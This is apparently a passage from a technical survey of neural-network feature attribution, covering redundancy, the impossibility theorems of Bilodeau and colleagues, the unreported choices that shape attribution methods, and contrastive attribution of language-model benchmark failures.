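Testing smaller sets does not always show which larger sets to test. If ten patches are interchangeable, removing any nine of them leaves the output unchanged. If patches 1 and 2 together are sufficient for the output, and so are patches 3 and 4, removing 1 and 2 has no effect, but removing 1 and 3 breaks both pairs. Shitole and colleagues point out that, in general, no method can learn rules of the form "1 and 2, or 3 and 4" with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

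In practice, researchers test only some of the possible subsets of patches. One of the searches by Shitole and colleagues starts with the ten patches that a heat map ranks highest and tests combinations of those. Another builds up several sets at once, adding one patch at a time and keeping the 15 best sets at each step, so it tests at most 225 new combinations per step. Both use a heat map to choose candidates, and a heat map can give a redundant patch a low score. Finding a sufficient subset this way therefore doesn't rule out others.

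### How redundancy spoils tests of attribution

Hooker and colleagues introduced remove-and-retrain in 2019 to test whether an attribution method finds the important inputs. Researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image and train a new network on what remains. If the ranking was good, accuracy should fall sharply. Without retraining, accuracy might fall merely because the altered images differ from those the original network was trained on.

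The test works poorly if the remaining pixels contain the same information as the deleted ones. Suppose ten inputs are exact copies of the answer and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution ranks that input highest, but a new network trained without it can use another copy, so accuracy stays at 100%. Deleting an irrelevant input would also leave accuracy at 100%, so the test cannot distinguish the correct ranking from a useless one.

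Images have a good deal of this redundancy. Carter and colleagues found that new networks could classify about half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly from a random 5% of the pixels. If accuracy stays high after pixels are removed, the attribution method may have selected the wrong pixels, or it may have selected the right ones and others could replace them.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose to measure how well an attribution method copes with redundancy. Their redundancy score, ERI-R, starts from a feature x_j that partly copies another feature x_i:

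x_j = αx_i + √(1 − α²) Z

Z is independent noise, and x_j approaches an exact copy as α approaches 1. They then "collapse" the pair by deleting x_j and replacing x_i with x_i + αx_i. They compute the attributions for the collapsed input and compare them with the original attributions after dropping the share of x_j. If the average difference is Δ, the score is

ERI-R = 1 / (1 + Δ)

A score of 1 means perfect consistency. Using the score requires assuming that the researcher knows which features are redundant and that this way of merging them is right.

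A small example suggests that it may not be. Take two exact copies at the input (1, 1), use gradient × input, and treat a deleted feature as zero. If the model is f = x₁, the shares are 1 and 0. Dropping x₂ leaves x₁ with a share of 1, but the collapsed input has x₁ = 2, which gives it a share of 2. The difference is 1 and the score is ½. If the model is f = x₂ instead, x₁ has a share of 0 both before and after the collapse, so the score is a perfect 1, even though the only feature that mattered has been removed. The scores differ although the attributions are accurate in both cases.

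Sengupta and colleagues also prove that the score approaches 1 as the copy becomes exact. But their proof assumes that the attributions agree after the collapse in this limit, which is also what the theorem concludes. In their experiments on three datasets, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a method that shuffles features all had differences between 0.96 and 1, so the score hardly separated them. MCIR, a method designed to merge dependent features, had a difference of exactly zero by construction. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that never changes also gets a perfect score, even though the user learns nothing from it, and describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient.

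### Whether attributions can beat guessing

Even with better tests, some questions cannot be answered from attributions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to know how the output would change if one feature changed slightly, such as a loan applicant asking whether a higher income would help. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's share depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy both conditions.

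One input is enough to show the problem. With a single input, completeness forces the share to equal f(x) − f(x′), whatever the function does in between or nearby. The following three functions all equal 0 at the baseline, t = 0, and 1 at the actual input, t = 1:

| Function | Share of t | Effect of a slight increase in t |
|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | output rises |
| min(2t, 1) | 1 | no effect |
| min(3t, 2 − t) | 1 | output falls |

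A user who sees only the share cannot tell which effect to expect. The example extends by linearity to models with many inputs, since these functions can be terms in a sum.

The general theorem compares any two ways in which the output might respond as a feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. It makes two assumptions:

- the baseline gives some probability to values of the feature outside that range
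- the class of possible models includes functions that show either response within the range and are piecewise linear elsewhere

Neural networks with ReLUs can satisfy the second assumption. Let the specificity of a test be its lowest chance of a correct verdict over all models with the first response, and its sensitivity the lowest chance over all models with the second. For any test that uses only the attributions,

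specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, which already reaches this limit, while a perfect test would give 1. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so attributing the output to groups does not avoid the limit.

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. For a small enough change, the gradient reliably distinguishes a feature that affects the output from one that does not. It can do this because it ignores the baseline, which is also why it fails for larger changes.

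The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may rarely behave like the third function. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with a family of simple curves, ax^n − x, where a is random. With x = 1 and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagreed with the slope in at least a quarter of cases. They also trained networks on eight datasets and tested how well attribution methods predicted whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did on images. Single pixels are a hard test, however, because changing one usually has almost no effect on the output.

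Another reply is that shares are meant to divide the difference between the output and the baseline output, not to predict the effect of a small change. The formula divides this difference correctly for all three functions in the table, but that doesn't justify reading a positive share as advice to increase the feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model to answer it. For example, the third function outputs 1.1 at t = 0.9 and 0.9 at t = 1.1, so increasing t lowers the output. A few runs can settle a narrow question like this. But when the question is whether any group of inputs matters jointly, there are too many combinations to test them all, and attributions may still be useful for choosing which ones to try.

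A later theorem, from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), depends directly on redundancy. It states that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here appears to mean that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the shares have a fixed sum. The proof assumes only that some equally good models rank the features differently. Among the models f_c, for example, x₁ gets all the credit when c = 0, and x₂ gets it all when c = −1. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change with c, although the predictions on real data do not. Averaging the two models gives each feature a stable share of ½, but then the features are tied. For exact copies, a tie seems right for someone interested in the data, but not for an engineer who has to maintain one particular model.

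### Unstated choices

Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution to choices that researchers make without reporting them. Their taxonomy, from July 2026, names five:

- the value function, which defines what the output is when a feature is absent
- the reference, or baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
- the distribution of altered inputs that counts as the neighbourhood
- the rule that determines which quantity a method conserves as it passes credit back through the layers

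The split of credit between redundant inputs can depend on the path alone. Integrated gradients uses a straight line, which gives each input of the alarm function a share of ½. If the path instead raises x₁ to 1 before raising x₂, the slopes along it give x₁ a share of 1 and x₂ a share of 0. Raising x₂ first swaps these shares. All three attributions are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the change in output, and none involves an error.

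Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies. They also cite Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. But Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about what a user can infer from complete and linear attributions, which is a different claim.

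A checklist would help readers see why two heat maps differ, but it would not remove the ambiguity in the models f_c. Two teams could report the same five choices, train equally accurate networks and still credit different copies of an input.

### A use on real failures

Despite these limits, attributions can help to find out why a model made a particular mistake. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, a study from April 2026, examined language models that failed tasks from standard benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong word or word fragment and a better alternative, and attributed the difference

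score of the wrong word − score of the better word

to the words of the input. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, so the result shows what favoured the mistake. They calculated the shares with a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Failures collected | Share suitable for analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
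| GAIA2 | acting as an agent, with long inputs | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

In most of the cases analysed from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the shares of the input words were enough to reveal a likely reason for the failure. Most often, a relevant word had too little influence. For example, one prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and a small model was about to write a comma. The share of the word "commas" should have counted against this but did not, although it clearly did in a larger model of the same family.

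In mathematics, by contrast, a substantial fraction of the failures remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the influence through the model's layers. In one failure, the model had computed that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, but then wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. Knowing that the numbers in the prompt were relevant does not show where the calculation went wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such errors may require tracing individual neurons.

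The favourable results apply to a selected group of failures. Tan and colleagues kept a case only if replacing one word put the model back on a correct course and the model had clearly preferred the wrong word. This excluded about four fifths of the failures outside mathematics, including any that built up gradually over many steps. People also judged whether an attribution revealed the reason for a failure, and a plausible pattern can convince people even when it is wrong. Redundancy could also give an instruction a low share of the attribution, if other words in the prompt conveyed the same instruction.

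Tan and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on anyone's judgement. On average, masking about two of the words with the highest shares was enough to stop the model from making its mistake. The attributions had therefore narrowed a long prompt to a few words worth testing, and rerunning the model confirmed that those words mattered.
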